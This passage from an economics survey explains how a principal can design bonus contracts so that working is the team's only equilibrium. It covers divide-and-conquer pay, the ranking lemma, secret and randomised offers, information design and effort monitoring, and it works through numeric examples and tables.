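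Wu proves that this holds whenever success depends only on how many agents work. The proof starts with nobody working and adds agents one at a time, beginning with the one whose bonus is highest relative to his effort cost. Each new agent has the same marginal contribution as those already working, who need less motivation than he does, so they all stay. The process can stop only at an equilibrium. If all working is the only equilibrium, the process must therefore get past the second step of 1/6, which requires at least two agents with bonuses of 3. The bonuses that keep the process going also let the agents reason their way to working.

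Agents who contribute equally may still have different costs of effort. Wu shows that the principal should then give the large bonuses to the agents with the lowest costs. If one of the three agents had a cost of 1 instead of 1/2, he would need a bonus of 6 to join a single colleague but only 3 to join two. The bonuses would total 9 if he were the last to join and 10.5 if he were one of the first two.

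### A manager and two assistants

In Wu's second example, one of the three agents is a manager who achieves little alone but works well with either of the other two, here called assistants. Effort still costs each of them 1/2. The project succeeds with probability 1/6 if only the manager works, 1/2 if only one assistant does, 3/4 if the manager and one assistant do, 2/3 if both assistants do, and 1 if all three do. These are the bonuses they need:

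| | If nobody else works | If only one assistant works | If only the manager works | If both others work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 3 | 2 | – | 3/2 |
| Each assistant | 1 | 3 | 6/7 | 2 |

The minimum-bonus contract pays the assistants 2 each and the manager 3/2, a total of 5.5. Under this contract, it is an equilibrium for one assistant to work alone. To remove this equilibrium, the principal must pay the manager at least 2 or the other assistant at least 3. The cheaper option is to pay all three slightly more than 2, for a total of just over 6. Wu shows that all three working is then the only Nash equilibrium, even allowing for mixed strategies.

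Agents without a shared history might still shirk at these bonuses. The manager might fear that nobody else will work, and each assistant might fear that only the other assistant will. These fears cannot all be correct, since an assistant would work if nobody else did, and the manager would join an assistant who was working alone. But each fear is reasonable for an agent who doesn't know what the others believe. It costs 7 to make working the only rationalizable choice, for instance with a bonus of 3 for the manager and 2 for each assistant. The manager then works whatever the assistants do, and the assistants can rely on that.

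Between these two cases lies correlated equilibrium, in which agents may base their choices on related signals, such as a roster, and each must want to follow his own signal once he has seen it. Suppose the roster always tells the manager to shirk. On one project in seven it tells both assistants to shirk, and on the other six it tells exactly one of them to work, each equally often. An assistant whom it tells to shirk thinks that the other is working with probability 3/4. His average contribution would be 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at a bonus of 2 he is just willing to shirk. The manager's average contribution would be 1/7 × 1/6 + 6/7 × 1/4 = 5/21, so he shirks unless his bonus exceeds 2.1. (Slightly different odds keep the assistants obedient at bonuses slightly above 2.)

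Independent choices cannot produce this pattern. An assistant would hold back only if the other worked at least three quarters of the time. If both sometimes held back, at least 1.5 assistants would therefore be working on average, and the manager would want to work too. With the roster, the average is only 6/7. Removing such correlated equilibria costs about 6.1, with a bonus of about 2.1 for the manager and 2 for each assistant.

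Wu recommends Nash equilibrium for experienced teams that cannot coordinate their choices, correlated equilibrium for experienced teams that can talk, and rationalizability for people who have never worked together. The recommendation for teams that can talk is less convincing in this example, because agents who could discuss the roster would have good reason to abandon it. Under the roster, the manager earns about 0.86 on average and each assistant about 0.64, but each of the three would earn 1.5 if everybody worked.

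Wu also finds that making working the only correlated equilibrium costs as much as making it the only rationalizable choice if the agents agree about which groups of colleagues make them more productive. The manager and the assistants disagree, because the manager contributes least when nobody else works, while an assistant contributes more when working alone than when both others work. In Wu's two other examples, making working the only Nash equilibrium costs 4.5 and 12, while making it the only rationalizable choice costs about 5.2 and 13.3. These gaps are modest compared with the jump from 4.5 to 7.5 in the example with identical agents, where the principal pays to remove bad Nash equilibria.

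Small doubts about payoffs are another possible reason to pay for more than a unique Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is robust if every game with almost always the same payoffs has an equilibrium in which players almost always make the same choices. Morris and Shin report that a unique correlated equilibrium is always robust, while a unique Nash equilibrium may not be. But they also report Ui's finding that the outcome with the highest potential is robust, under a slightly weaker definition. That outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, so if everyone working is the only Nash equilibrium under a bonus contract, everyone working must have the highest potential. Small doubts about payoffs therefore cannot remove the working equilibrium, although they might create other equilibria.

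## What does it cost to make working the only equilibrium?

The minimum-bonus contract costs 4, but it leaves the complements team with a shirking equilibrium. Removing that equilibrium raises the cost to about 6, with bonuses slightly above 4 and 2. The principal can keep the cost this low only by offering different bonuses to two identical agents.

### Divide and conquer

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) presents a general model of one principal who trades with many agents, where each trade affects the other agents. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens if the principal cannot count on the agents to play its preferred equilibrium. If agents are more eager to trade when others trade, the principal can win over some of them with generous offers, and their participation makes the rest cheaper to attract. Economists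 call this strategy divide and conquer.

In an example from Boone's *Industrial Organization Theory* (2018), a supplier wants two buyers to sign exclusive contracts that would keep out a rival. The rival enters only if neither buyer signs. Each buyer earns 500 if the rival enters and 165 if it stays out, while the supplier earns 50 if the rival enters and 500 if it stays out. A buyer who expects the other to refuse needs 335 to sign, and the supplier cannot afford to pay both buyers that much. But if it pays one buyer slightly more than 335, the rival stays out whatever the other buyer does, so the other buyer will sign for a tiny payment. The supplier keeps about 165. Segal finds that banning a principal from offering agents different contracts reduces trade in such cases and typically makes the outcome more efficient.

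Segal's principal pays for actions it can observe, and *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003) applies the idea to hidden effort. In the three-agent version of the complements team, the cheapest bonuses that make working the only equilibrium are slightly above 8, 4 and 2. The first agent works even if he expects the others to shirk, the second works as long as he expects the first to work, and the third works if he expects both of them to. The bonuses total just over 14, compared with 6 for the minimum-bonus contract.

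With n agents, the bonuses are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^n, which add up to 2^(n+1) − 2. The minimum-bonus contract costs only 2n.

| Number of agents | Minimum-bonus contract | Cheapest contract that leaves only the working equilibrium | Cheapest equal bonuses that do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

The premium grows this fast because each shirker halves the chance of success. If a shirker completed his task with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2, the minimum-bonus contract for ten agents would cost 100 and the divide-and-conquer contract about 168. Each agent would be harder to motivate because his effort would matter less, but each colleague's shirking would reduce the chance of success by less.

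A principal who plans for the worst may therefore give up on a large team altogether. Suppose success is worth V, and the principal motivates k of the n agents in this way and pays the others nothing. Its expected profit is then

2^k × (V/2^n − 2) + 2.

This rises with k if V exceeds 2^(n+1) and falls with k if V is smaller, so the principal should pay either everybody or nobody. With ten agents, it should pay them only if success is worth more than 2,048. If it trusted them to play the working equilibrium, a value slightly above 20 would be enough.

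The cost is high because the work is divided among people who cannot rely on each other. In a lecture on the same model, Winter (2024) considers giving all the tasks to one agent, who bears the effort cost of each. The agent needs a bonus of 3/(1 − 1/8), or about 3.43, for three tasks and about 10.01 for ten.

### The ranking lemma

To show that no cheaper contract exists, put the agents in any order and number them accordingly. A ranking scheme pays agent i

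b_i = c_i / [P({1, …, i}) − P({1, …, i−1})],

which makes him just willing to work if the agents ahead of him work and those behind him shirk. The ranking lemma, which Halac states for increasing externalities in general, has two parts. If the success function is supermodular, every ranking scheme, slightly raised, leaves all working as the only equilibrium. And any contract that leaves only this equilibrium costs at least as much as some ranking scheme.

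The proof of the first part starts with agent 1. His bonus is slightly more than he needs to be willing to work when no one else does. His effort contributes least in that case, so working is his dominant strategy. Agent 2 can therefore assume that agent 1 works. Agent 2's bonus is enough to make him work if only agent 1 does, and his effort would contribute more if others worked too, so he also works. The same reasoning applies to each remaining agent in turn.

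For the second part, suppose a set of bonuses makes all working the only equilibrium. Everybody shirking is then not an equilibrium, so at least one agent, say agent 1, would gain by working. His bonus must exceed c_1 / [P({1}) − P(∅)], which is what a ranking scheme would pay him in first place. Agent 1 working alone is not an equilibrium either, and he does not want to stop, so another agent, say agent 2, must want to join him. Agent 2's bonus must exceed what the ranking scheme would pay him in second place. Both agents want to keep working because efforts are complements, so a third must want to join, and so on until everybody works. Each agent's bonus is therefore higher than under the ranking scheme for this order.

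The principal's problem is now just to find the cheapest order. When the agents are identical, every order costs the same.

### Why identical agents get different bonuses

For identical agents, the same reasoning gives the cheapest bonuses even if the success function is not supermodular. Let

t_k = c / [P(k) − P(k−1)]

be the bonus at which an agent is just willing to be the k-th to work, and number the agents from the highest bonus to the lowest. As in Wu's argument for identical agents, the process that starts with nobody working has to get past every step, so agent k's bonus must exceed t_k. The agents ahead of him have bonuses at least as high as his, so theirs must exceed t_k as well. Agent j's bonus must therefore exceed every threshold from t_j to t_n, and the cheapest choice is

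b_j = the largest of t_j, t_(j+1), …, t_n.

Paying slightly more than these bonuses is also sufficient to make working the only equilibrium. Agent 1 then works whatever the others do, agent 2 works whenever at least one other agent does, and so on. In the substitutes team, the thresholds are 2 and 4, so both agents get a bonus of 4. In Wu's team of three, where two people who disagree are deadlocked, the thresholds are 1, 3 and 3/2, and the bonuses are 3, 3 and 3/2.

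Two of Winter's results follow from this formula. First, the bonuses all differ exactly when marginal contributions rise at every step. The thresholds then fall, so agent j's bonus is t_j. If some step adds no more than the one before it, the agents at those two steps get the same bonus. Second, everyone gets the same bonus exactly when no step adds less than the final step, because t_n is then the largest threshold. Diminishing returns are sufficient for equal bonuses but not necessary.

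In the three-agent complements team, the agents work equally hard and contribute equally, but after effort costs the first keeps 7, the second 3 and the third 1. Winter uses this to explain why firms create ranks that carry no authority, or pay very different bonuses to managers at the same level. The argument requires the agents to know each other's bonuses, because the third agent accepts a bonus of 2 only when he knows his colleagues have 8 and 4. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are secret and an agent who receives an unexpected offer does not change his beliefs about the others.

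Unequal pay also depends on which equilibrium the principal expects. Winter shows that if agents can agree to play the equilibrium they all prefer, equal minimum bonuses are best, even with increasing returns.

### Small differences and large pay gaps

If the agents are not quite identical, there may be only one cheapest order. Winter gives an example with three agents whose effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. In the cheapest contract, they get bonuses of 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The agent with the lowest cost should come first because the principal multiplies the first agent's cost by 8 and the last agent's by only 2. Tiny differences in how much the agents' tasks matter have a similar effect, and the bonuses in that example are 7.995, 3.999 and 2.001.

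However, the principal has very little reason to insist on this order, because reversing it would raise the total only from 14.00008 to 14.0002. A slight preference for one of the agents would outweigh that difference. The model therefore firmly predicts that pay will be unequal, but only weakly predicts who will get the most.

The order matters more when agents differ in how much they affect one another. Bernstein and Winter (2010) study a principal who pays agents to take part in a project in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, where each agent's gain depends on who else takes part. Suppose two agents could each earn 10 elsewhere and each gains 3 if the other takes part. To make joint participation the only equilibrium, the principal pays one of them 10 and the other 7, a total of 17. If instead one gains 5 and the other gains 1, the principal pays 10 to the agent who gains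 1 and only 5 to the other, a total of 15. If joint participation need only be one possible equilibrium, the principal can pay as little as 14 in both cases, so the premium for making it the only one falls from 3 to 1.

With more agents, Bernstein and Winter find the order by comparing every pair, as in a sports tournament. Agent A beats agent B if B gains more from A's presence than A gains from B's. The principal should rank the winner of each pair higher, because it can then deduct the loser's larger gain from the loser's payment. Sometimes no order fits every result, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The principal should then ignore the result with the smallest difference between the two gains.

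Bernstein and Winter illustrate the result with shopping malls, where large, well-known anchor stores attract customers for the other shops. They cite data from Gould and colleagues showing that anchor stores occupy over 58 percent of the leasable space but pay only 10 percent of the rent. The low rent fits the theory but is weak evidence for divide and conquer. A landlord who trusted the shops to coordinate would also charge anchor stores little, because anchor stores gain little from their neighbours.

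*Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2020) studies a related model of fundraising and finds that larger investors should typically get higher returns. Suppose that one investor has 10 to invest and another has 20, that each could safely earn 10 percent elsewhere, and that the project's chance of success is the capital raised divided by 30. If the firm makes the larger investor willing to invest even without the smaller one, it has to promise him 15 percent, because with his money alone the project succeeds two thirds of the time. The smaller investor then accepts 10 percent, and the firm pays 4 in total returns. If the firm starts with the smaller investor instead, he needs 30 percent, the larger one accepts 10 percent, and the total is 5.

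### Divide and conquer without extreme pessimism

The ranking lemma assumes that the principal plans for the worst equilibrium. Chan shows that the same contract also suits less pessimistic principals when payments depend on observed actions. In an example of Halac's, taking part in a project costs an agent 2 if he is alone and 1 if both agents take part. The divide-and-conquer contract pays them 2 and 1. Under potential maximisation, both take part if their payments total at least 3 and each gets at least 1. Payments of 1.5 each would therefore work too, but no total below 3 would. The unequal contract also totals 3, and it works under every more pessimistic prediction as well. A more pessimistic principal cannot pay less than one who relies on potential maximisation, so no contract is cheaper for either of them.

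When effort is hidden and bonuses depend on success, however, a principal who trusts the agents to play the potential-maximising equilibrium should pay each agent in the complements team slightly more than 8/3. This costs less in total than paying them 4 and 2. A principal would choose unequal bonuses if she were more pessimistic about which equilibrium the agents will play.

Chan's theorem also covers games with a weighted potential, in which each agent's gain from changing his action equals the change in the potential times a personal weight. The principal should put agents with low weights first, because they respond most strongly to money. In a network where agents benefit from their neighbours' participation, an agent's weight is the value he places on those benefits divided by his importance to his neighbours. The number of neighbours does not affect the ranking, because an agent at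 the centre of the network benefits many others but also benefits from all of them, and the two effects cancel.

The theorem allows some pairs of agents to be substitutes, provided the agents can be divided into groups with complements inside each group and substitutes between groups. The theorem does not always extend to more optimistic principals. Chan constructs a game in which the contract is suboptimal under every equilibrium selection rule that is not more pessimistic than potential maximisation.

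### When equal bonuses are cheapest

If identical agents should get unequal bonuses, equal bonuses can be right only for agents who differ. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, work out how much they must differ. In their model, the project succeeds only if every task does. An agent who works always completes his task, but some agents are more likely than others to complete theirs when they shirk. The principal should put first the agent whose effort most raises the chance that his own task succeeds.

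In the table, agent 1 completes his task half the time when he shirks, and agent 2's shirking does less and less harm. Each agent's effort cost is 1.

| Agent 2's chance of completing his task when he shirks | Minimum bonuses (agent 1, agent 2) | Bonuses that leave only the working equilibrium (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 2/3 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 3/4 | 2, 4 | 2.67, 4 |

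As agent 2's effort matters less, he needs a larger bonus to work. Agent 1 needs a smaller one, because agent 2's shirking is less of a threat to him. The pay gap therefore shrinks, then reverses and grows, even though the difference in productivity increases throughout.

Let m be the amount by which an agent's effort raises his chance of completing his own task. With more agents, the cheapest bonuses are equal if 1/m rises by exactly 1 from each agent to the next, as when m is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A team would fit this pattern exactly only by coincidence.

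Hoffman and colleagues suggest that professional basketball comes close. In the 2021–22 season, every player on the NBA championship team received the same playoff bonus of $371,233, although some contributed far more than others. The sequence that best fits players' measured productivity has m = 0.93 for the best player on a team and about 0.48 for the second best, and it closely follows the median at each rank. But the researchers ranked the players by productivity, so the figures had to fall from one rank to the next, and they chose the sequence's scale and starting point to fit the data. The study shows that equal bonuses are compatible with the theory, but it does not test the theory against other possible explanations, such as a fairness norm or a collective agreement.

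In *Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama 2025), a firm with identical workers chooses how to organise the work as well as what to pay. If one consultant does the analysis for a report and another does the writing, neither can achieve anything alone, so no bonus could persuade either to work without the other. If each does half of both tasks instead, a lone worker has a 50 percent chance of success. With an effort cost of 1, bonuses slightly above 2 each are then enough to make each consultant work even if the other doesn't.

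Hatakeyama proves that equal bonuses are always cheapest if the firm can choose almost any success function under which the project is certain to succeed when everybody works. The contributions of n workers can add up to at most 1, and each worker's bonus must be at least the effort cost c divided by one of those contributions. The total is smallest when each contribution is 1/n and each bonus is n × c. For two workers with an effort cost of 1, the total is 4, compared with 6 in the complements team and 8 in the substitutes team. For ten workers, it is 100, compared with 2,046.

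This is consistent with Winter, whose principal has to accept the technology as it is. It suggests that a firm with very unequal bonuses could save money by reorganising the work so that each person's effort matters equally. How much it could save depends on what is technically possible. For example, if two shirkers would still succeed a quarter of the time, the best the firm could do is have each person's effort add 3/8 to the probability of success, at a total cost of 5.33.

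### Unequal pay without a second equilibrium

In all these models, identical agents get different bonuses only if their efforts are complements at some stage. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, shows that unequal pay can also save money when efforts are perfect substitutes. The agents work towards a single breakthrough, such as a new drug. Each chooses an effort x per unit of time, and the breakthrough arrives at rate X, the sum of their efforts. The principal pays the bonuses when it arrives.

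An agent in this model is tempted to wait, because his colleagues might make the breakthrough without him. If the principal wants a total effort of X and the agents discount the future at rate r, an agent who is to make an effort of x needs a bonus of

v(x) = c′(x) + [c′(x) × X − c(x)] / r,

where c(x) is his effort cost and c′(x) is the cost of a little more effort. The first term is what he would need if he could not wait, and the second compensates him for not waiting.

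When an agent does little of the work, each further bit of effort requires a larger increase in his bonus than the last. But when he does most of the work, his colleagues do little that he could wait for, so the increases can start to shrink. They do shrink if agents are patient enough, effort costs do not rise too steeply, and X is large enough. The principal should then never have two agents in the range where the increases shrink, because shifting some effort from one to the other would lower the total bill. The cheapest contract either pays everyone the same bonus or pays one leader more than the several followers, who all get the same bonus.

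Suppose there are two agents, with r = 1 and c(x) = x^2.2 / 2.2, and the principal wants a total effort of 2. Equal bonuses would be about 2.55 each, a total of 5.09. The cheapest contract pays one agent (the leader) about 4.73 and the other (the follower) 0.06, a total of 4.79. The leader makes an effort of 1.96 and the follower only 0.04. The saving can be much smaller when the followers do a larger share of the work. In Yildirim's example with three agents, the leader gets 5.29 and makes an effort of 2.11, while each follower gets 0.90 and makes an effort of 0.44. The total of 7.09 is almost exactly what equal bonuses would cost.

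The two explanations differ on who works hardest. In Winter's model, everybody makes the same effort and the unequal bonuses remove bad equilibria. In Yildirim's, any set of bonuses has a single equilibrium, and the leader earns more because he works more. Two agents who made the same effort would get the same bonus. Unequal pay among similar colleagues is therefore evidence of divide and conquer only if they also work equally hard, which is difficult to establish when effort is hidden. The explanations also differ on team size. Among complements, the gap between the highest and lowest bonus widens as the team grows, but the gap between Yildirim's leader and followers narrows.

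## Can secret pay offers or monitoring lower the cost?

With public bonuses slightly above 4 and 2, the principal pays about 6 to remove the complements team's shirking equilibrium. Halac and colleagues show that the principal can do this for about 5.33 by making the offers privately, so that each agent knows his own bonus but only the probabilities of his colleague's possible bonuses. If the principal can also measure each agent's effort, even imprecisely, the cost falls much further.

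### A lottery over bonuses

Suppose the principal tosses a coin to decide whether agent 1's bonus is 4 or 2. Agent 1 learns the result, while agent 2 knows only that the coin was fair. Agent 2's own bonus is 8/3. (All bonuses are again slightly above the stated figures.)

If agent 1 gets 4, he works whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 therefore knows that agent 1 works at least half the time. Agent 2's average contribution is then at least 3/8, so a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make him work. Since agent 2 always works, agent 1 also works when he gets only 2. This removes the shirking equilibrium, and the expected total is 3 + 8/3 = 17/3, or about 5.67.

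In this lottery only agent 2 is unsure of his colleague's pay. A second lottery, over three equally likely pairs of offers, makes both agents unsure.

| Pair | Agent 1's bonus | Agent 2's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8/3 |
| B | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| C | 8/3 | 2 |

Shirking can now be ruled out one offer at a time. Agent 1 works if he gets 4. If agent 2 gets 8/3, the pair is A or B with equal odds, so agent 1 has the bonus of 4 half the time, which is enough for agent 2 to work. If agent 1 gets 8/3, the pair is B or C, so agent 2 has 8/3 half the time, and agent 1 works too. If agent 2 gets 2, he knows that the pair is C and that agent 1 works, so he also works. The expected total bonus is 50/9, or about 5.56.

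Longer chains cost the principal even less, but each agent then needs to know more than his own bonus. Suppose the principal secretly draws a whole number from 0 to 99. It tosses a coin to choose one agent, gives him the drawn number plus 1, and gives the other agent the drawn number plus 2. Each agent learns only his own number. The number 1 comes with a bonus of 4, the number 101 with a bonus of 2, and every other number with a bonus of 8/3.

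An agent with the number 57 knows that his colleague has 56 or 58, with equal odds. He works because an agent with 56 would work, and that agent relies on one with 55, and so on down to 1. The bonus of 4 that starts the chain comes up in only one draw in a hundred, and the expected total is 5.34. With m possible draws, the expected total is 16/3 + 2/(3m), which is 6, 17/3 and 50/9 for m = 1, 2 and 3 and approaches 16/3 as m grows. The agents must see their numbers, because if they saw only a bonus of 8/3, each would be almost sure that his colleague had the same bonus, and they could again both shirk.

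### Why sharing the doubt saves money

An agent who thinks his colleague works with probability q needs a bonus of 4/(1 + q), so a given increase in his confidence lowers the bonus more when q is low. Raising q from 0 to 1/2 lowers the bonus from 4 to 8/3, a saving of 4/3. Raising it from 1/2 to 1 saves only another 2/3.

The principal cannot fully assure both agents that the other will work. For any pair of offers, one agent must have a reason to work that doesn't rely on the other working. The probabilities with which the two agents can rely on each other therefore add up to 1 on average. Public bonuses set these probabilities at 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, and cost 4 + 2 = 6. An even split, with 1/2 for each agent, costs 8/3 + 8/3 = 16/3, or about 5.33.

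Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme of private bonuses can do better. The required bonus is convex in an agent's belief about his place in the chain, so an agent whose confidence varies costs more on average than one who always holds the average belief. The principal should therefore tell agents as little as possible about their places. It should also give identical agents the same beliefs, so that they need the same bonus. Paying them unequally, which is unavoidable in the cheapest public contract, wastes money when offers are private.

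In a larger team, each of n identical agents should believe he is equally likely to hold any place in the chain. His expected contribution is then [P(n) − P(0)]/n, and his bonus is n × c / [P(n) − P(0)].

| Size of complements team | Minimum-bonus contract | Secret offers, in the limit | Cheapest public bonuses that leave only the working equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.29 | 14 |
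| 10 | 20 | 100.1 | 2,046 |

In the two-agent team, secrecy lowers the better-paid agent's payoff after effort costs from 3 to 1.67, but raises the other's from 1 to 1.67.

The bonus of 8/3 is also the one at which the outcome where both agents work has the highest potential. *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) derives the cheapest secret bonuses from this condition. These bonuses have the smallest sum among all those for which no smaller group of workers has a higher potential than the full team.

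For identical agents the connection is easy to see. If all n agents start working, the potential changes by

P(n) − P(0) − n × c/b.

Dividing by n gives an agent's average contribution across the places he could hold in the chain, minus c/b. He gains from working exactly when this difference is positive. The secret offers remove the shirking equilibrium, but publicly offering each agent slightly more than 8/3 does not.

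When agents differ, the best secret bonuses change gradually with their effort costs. Suppose agent 1's effort cost is 1 and agent 2's is 2.25. The cheapest secret bonuses approach 3.33 and 5, for a total of 8.33, compared with public bonuses of 4 and 4.5, which total 8.5. Agent 2 gets more assurance because doubt raises the bonus an agent needs by more when his effort cost is higher. He can count on agent 1's effort with probability 0.8, while agent 1 can count on his with probability 0.2. Once agent 2's effort cost reaches 4, the principal does best to give him full assurance, and secrecy no longer saves anything.

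Halac and colleagues find that an agent's bonus always rises with his own effort cost under secret offers but can fall under public ones. For example, under public offers, if agent 1's cost is 1 and agent 2's rises from 0.99 to 1.01, agent 2 moves from first place to second and his bonus falls from 3.96 to 2.02.

These savings depend on complements. In the substitutes team, the minimum-bonus contract already makes working dominant, so the principal gains nothing from hiding offers.

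### Promises that nobody can check

The agents must believe that the principal runs the lottery. In the first scheme, the principal would save money by skipping the coin toss and always giving agent 1 a bonus of 2. If agent 2 suspected this, he would have no reason to expect agent 1 to work, and both might shirk. The promise to run the lottery is harder to believe in large teams. With a thousand possible draws, the ten-agent scheme costs about 107 on average, but in one draw in a thousand the principal must promise one agent a bonus of 1,024, which may be far more than the project is worth.

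*Providing Incentives with Private Contracts* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2022) studies a principal who cannot commit in this way. In one case of its model, a project worth 1 succeeds with probability √(e₁ × e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the agents' efforts, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. If contracts are public, the principal does best by offering each agent a bonus of 0.25. Each agent then exerts effort of 0.125, and the principal earns 0.0625.

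Now suppose that the offers are private and each agent expects his colleague to have a bonus of 0.25. The principal can cut both bonuses to 0.2 and earn 0.0646, because each agent sees and reacts to only the cut in his own bonus. But in the equilibrium with positive effort, the agents anticipate this and expect bonuses of 0.2 from the start. Each then makes an effort of only 0.1, and the principal earns 0.06. In this example, pay, effort and profit are all lower than with public offers.

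The principal can partly remedy this by giving one agent a budget and letting him write his colleague's contract. He then knows what his colleague will earn, which encourages him to work. But he also keeps too much of the budget for himself. Buffa and colleagues find that the arrangement therefore benefits the principal only if both agents are sufficiently skilled and similar.

Even a principal who can commit loses the advantage of secret offers if agents can prove to each other what they have been offered. Suppose agent 1 shows that he got the bonus of 2 in the first lottery. When the bonuses are known to be 2 and 8/3, there is an equilibrium in which both agents shirk. Staying silent would not help agent 1 if agent 2 takes silence as a sign of the low bonus. Halac and colleagues show that when agents' effort is equally productive, there is always an equilibrium in which they all reveal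 their offers and then coordinate on the least effort those offers allow. A principal who plans for the worst equilibrium can therefore do no better than with public bonuses.

Halac and colleagues offer this as a reason many private employers in the United States forbid their staff to discuss pay. An employer could also want secrecy to strengthen its position in wage bargaining, but their explanation applies even where workers have no bargaining power. On their account, laws that force firms to reveal pay could make pay less equal. Yuan objects in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (2026) that such laws are spreading and that firms can rely less and less on private contracts.

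The principal can bring the cost close to the minimum of 4 if it may also hide an agent's own bonus from him. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of a fixed bonus of 4, and knows whether he has it. If he doesn't, his bonus is 200 when his colleague has the fixed bonus and zero otherwise. A colleague with the fixed bonus always works, so when the agent's bonus is 200, his effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success. Working therefore raises his expected pay by 0.01 × 200 × 1/2 = 1, just enough to cover his effort. The principal's expected total payment is 4.04. Halac and colleagues say this scheme may be unrealistic, since employees normally know the terms of their own contracts.

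### Secret offers that make pay less equal

The leader-and-follower chain gives identical agents nearly equal pay because the principal coordinates their offers. Halac and colleagues contrast it with the approach of Eliaz and Spiegler (2015), which, applied to this problem, would draw each agent's bonus separately from the same distribution. Suppose the principal draws a number q at random between 0 and 1 for each agent and sets his bonus at 4/(1 + q). The agent knows that his colleague has a higher bonus with probability q, and he is willing to work if colleagues with higher bonuses work. An agent offered the top bonus of 4 works whatever his colleague does, so agents with slightly lower bonuses work too, and the same reasoning extends down to a bonus of 2. The expected total is about 5.55, slightly less than with the three-pair lottery, but two identical agents almost never get the same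 bonus.

Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contract with Career Concerns*, find a similar spread of bonuses when an employer has just one worker. Future employers will judge the worker's ability by whether his project succeeded. If ability affects success mainly when he works, employers who expect him to have shirked will learn little about his ability from a success. He then has less to gain from succeeding, so he may shirk. Future employers' expectations affect his incentive to work as a colleague's effort does in a team.

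In a simple example, effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success by 1/2. Success adds q to his future pay, where q is the probability the market assigns to his having worked. He therefore works if his bonus is at least 2 − q. A bonus of 1 is enough if the market is sure he worked (q = 1), but a single bonus that rules out shirking has to be 2, because it must be enough even if the market is sure he shirked (q = 0).

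The employer can instead draw the bonus at random between 1 and 2 and hide the result from the market, which knows only the odds. A worker with a bonus near 2 works regardless of his reputation. If the market knows that he works at any bonus above 1.7, then q is at least 0.3, which makes a bonus of 1.7 sufficient. The same reasoning applies to each lower bonus down to 1, so he works whatever bonus he draws, and the average bonus is 1.5. If the market could see each bonus, the employer would have to pay 2 every time.

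Private offers therefore create unequal pay among identical workers here, although they removed it in the team. In the team, the principal can make private offers to both workers, which spreads the doubt evenly between them. Here the only belief is the market's belief about the worker, and the employer has to support it by paying some high bonuses.

Gan and Li apply the result to laws that forbid employers to ask applicants about past wages, which 22 American states have adopted since 2017. Legislators hope to stop pay differences between groups from persisting. Based on their model, Gan and Li suggest that such laws could also create new differences within a group. The size of this effect is an empirical question. Studies usually find that pay varies among workers who look alike in the data, but this has many other possible explanations.

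### Telling only one agent about the project

The principal can also create useful doubt through what it tells agents about the work, while keeping their bonuses equal and public. Suppose the complements team's project is equally likely to be hard or easy, and only the principal can find out which.

| Chance of success | Nobody works | One works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard project | 0 | 3/8 | 1 |
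| Easy project | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

If neither agent knows which project they have, their incentives depend on the averages across projects, and equal bonuses have to exceed 4 to remove the shirking equilibrium. If both know, the bonuses have to exceed 8, because a lone worker adds only 1/8 to an easy project's chance of success. But if only agent 2 knows, slightly more than 8/3 each is enough.

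Agent 2 works on a hard project whatever agent 1 does, because his work adds at least 3/8. Agent 1 knows this, so he expects his own work to add 5/8 to a hard project and at least 1/8 to an easy one. That averages at least 3/8, so he works. Given that agent 1 works, agent 2 adds 3/8 to an easy project, so he works on easy projects too.

*Asymmetric information allocation to avoid coordination failure* (Moriya and Yamashita, 2018) shows that informing only one agent about the project is worthwhile when complementarity is strong relative to the difference between the possible projects. The drawback is that the informed agent must be willing to work even when he learns that his effort matters little. Suppose that the first and second workers add 0.4 and 0.6 on a hard project but only 0.1 and 0.2 on an easy one. Equal bonuses then have to exceed 5 if the principal informs one agent, compared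 with 4 if it informs neither.

Morris and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of agents and types of project. If one type of project makes a lone worker productive enough, the cheapest public scheme pays identical agents the same bonus, n × c divided by the average of P(n) − P(0). This equals the bonus under secret pay, which is 8/3 in the example above. So a firm that has to publish its pay could still save money, as long as the work is uncertain in the right way and the agents don't share what they know.

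Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information*, let the principal choose both secret pay and what agents learn about the project. The principal first decides how the agents' order should depend on the state of the project, and then decides separately for each agent how much he should learn about the order and the state. Their *Online Appendix for "Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information"* works out a case in which one agent's effort cost may be high or low and the other's is fixed. The first agent should learn his cost and, when it is high, get more assurance that his colleague will work, and the second should learn nothing about the order.

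### Measuring each agent's own effort

In the models so far, the principal sees only whether the team succeeds. In *Monitoring Team Members*, Camboni and Porcellacchia (2023) add a noisy measure of each worker's effort and ask how a principal who fears that the workers do not trust each other should use this measure.

Suppose that in the complements team the principal gets a report on each agent that is correct with probability 0.8. The principal can pay an agent whenever the report is good, or only when the report is good and the project succeeds.

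| When the agent gets his bonus | What he can count on | Bonus needed | Expected pay if both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good report and success | His colleague works | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Good report alone | Nothing | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Good report and success | Nothing | 2.86 | 2.29 |

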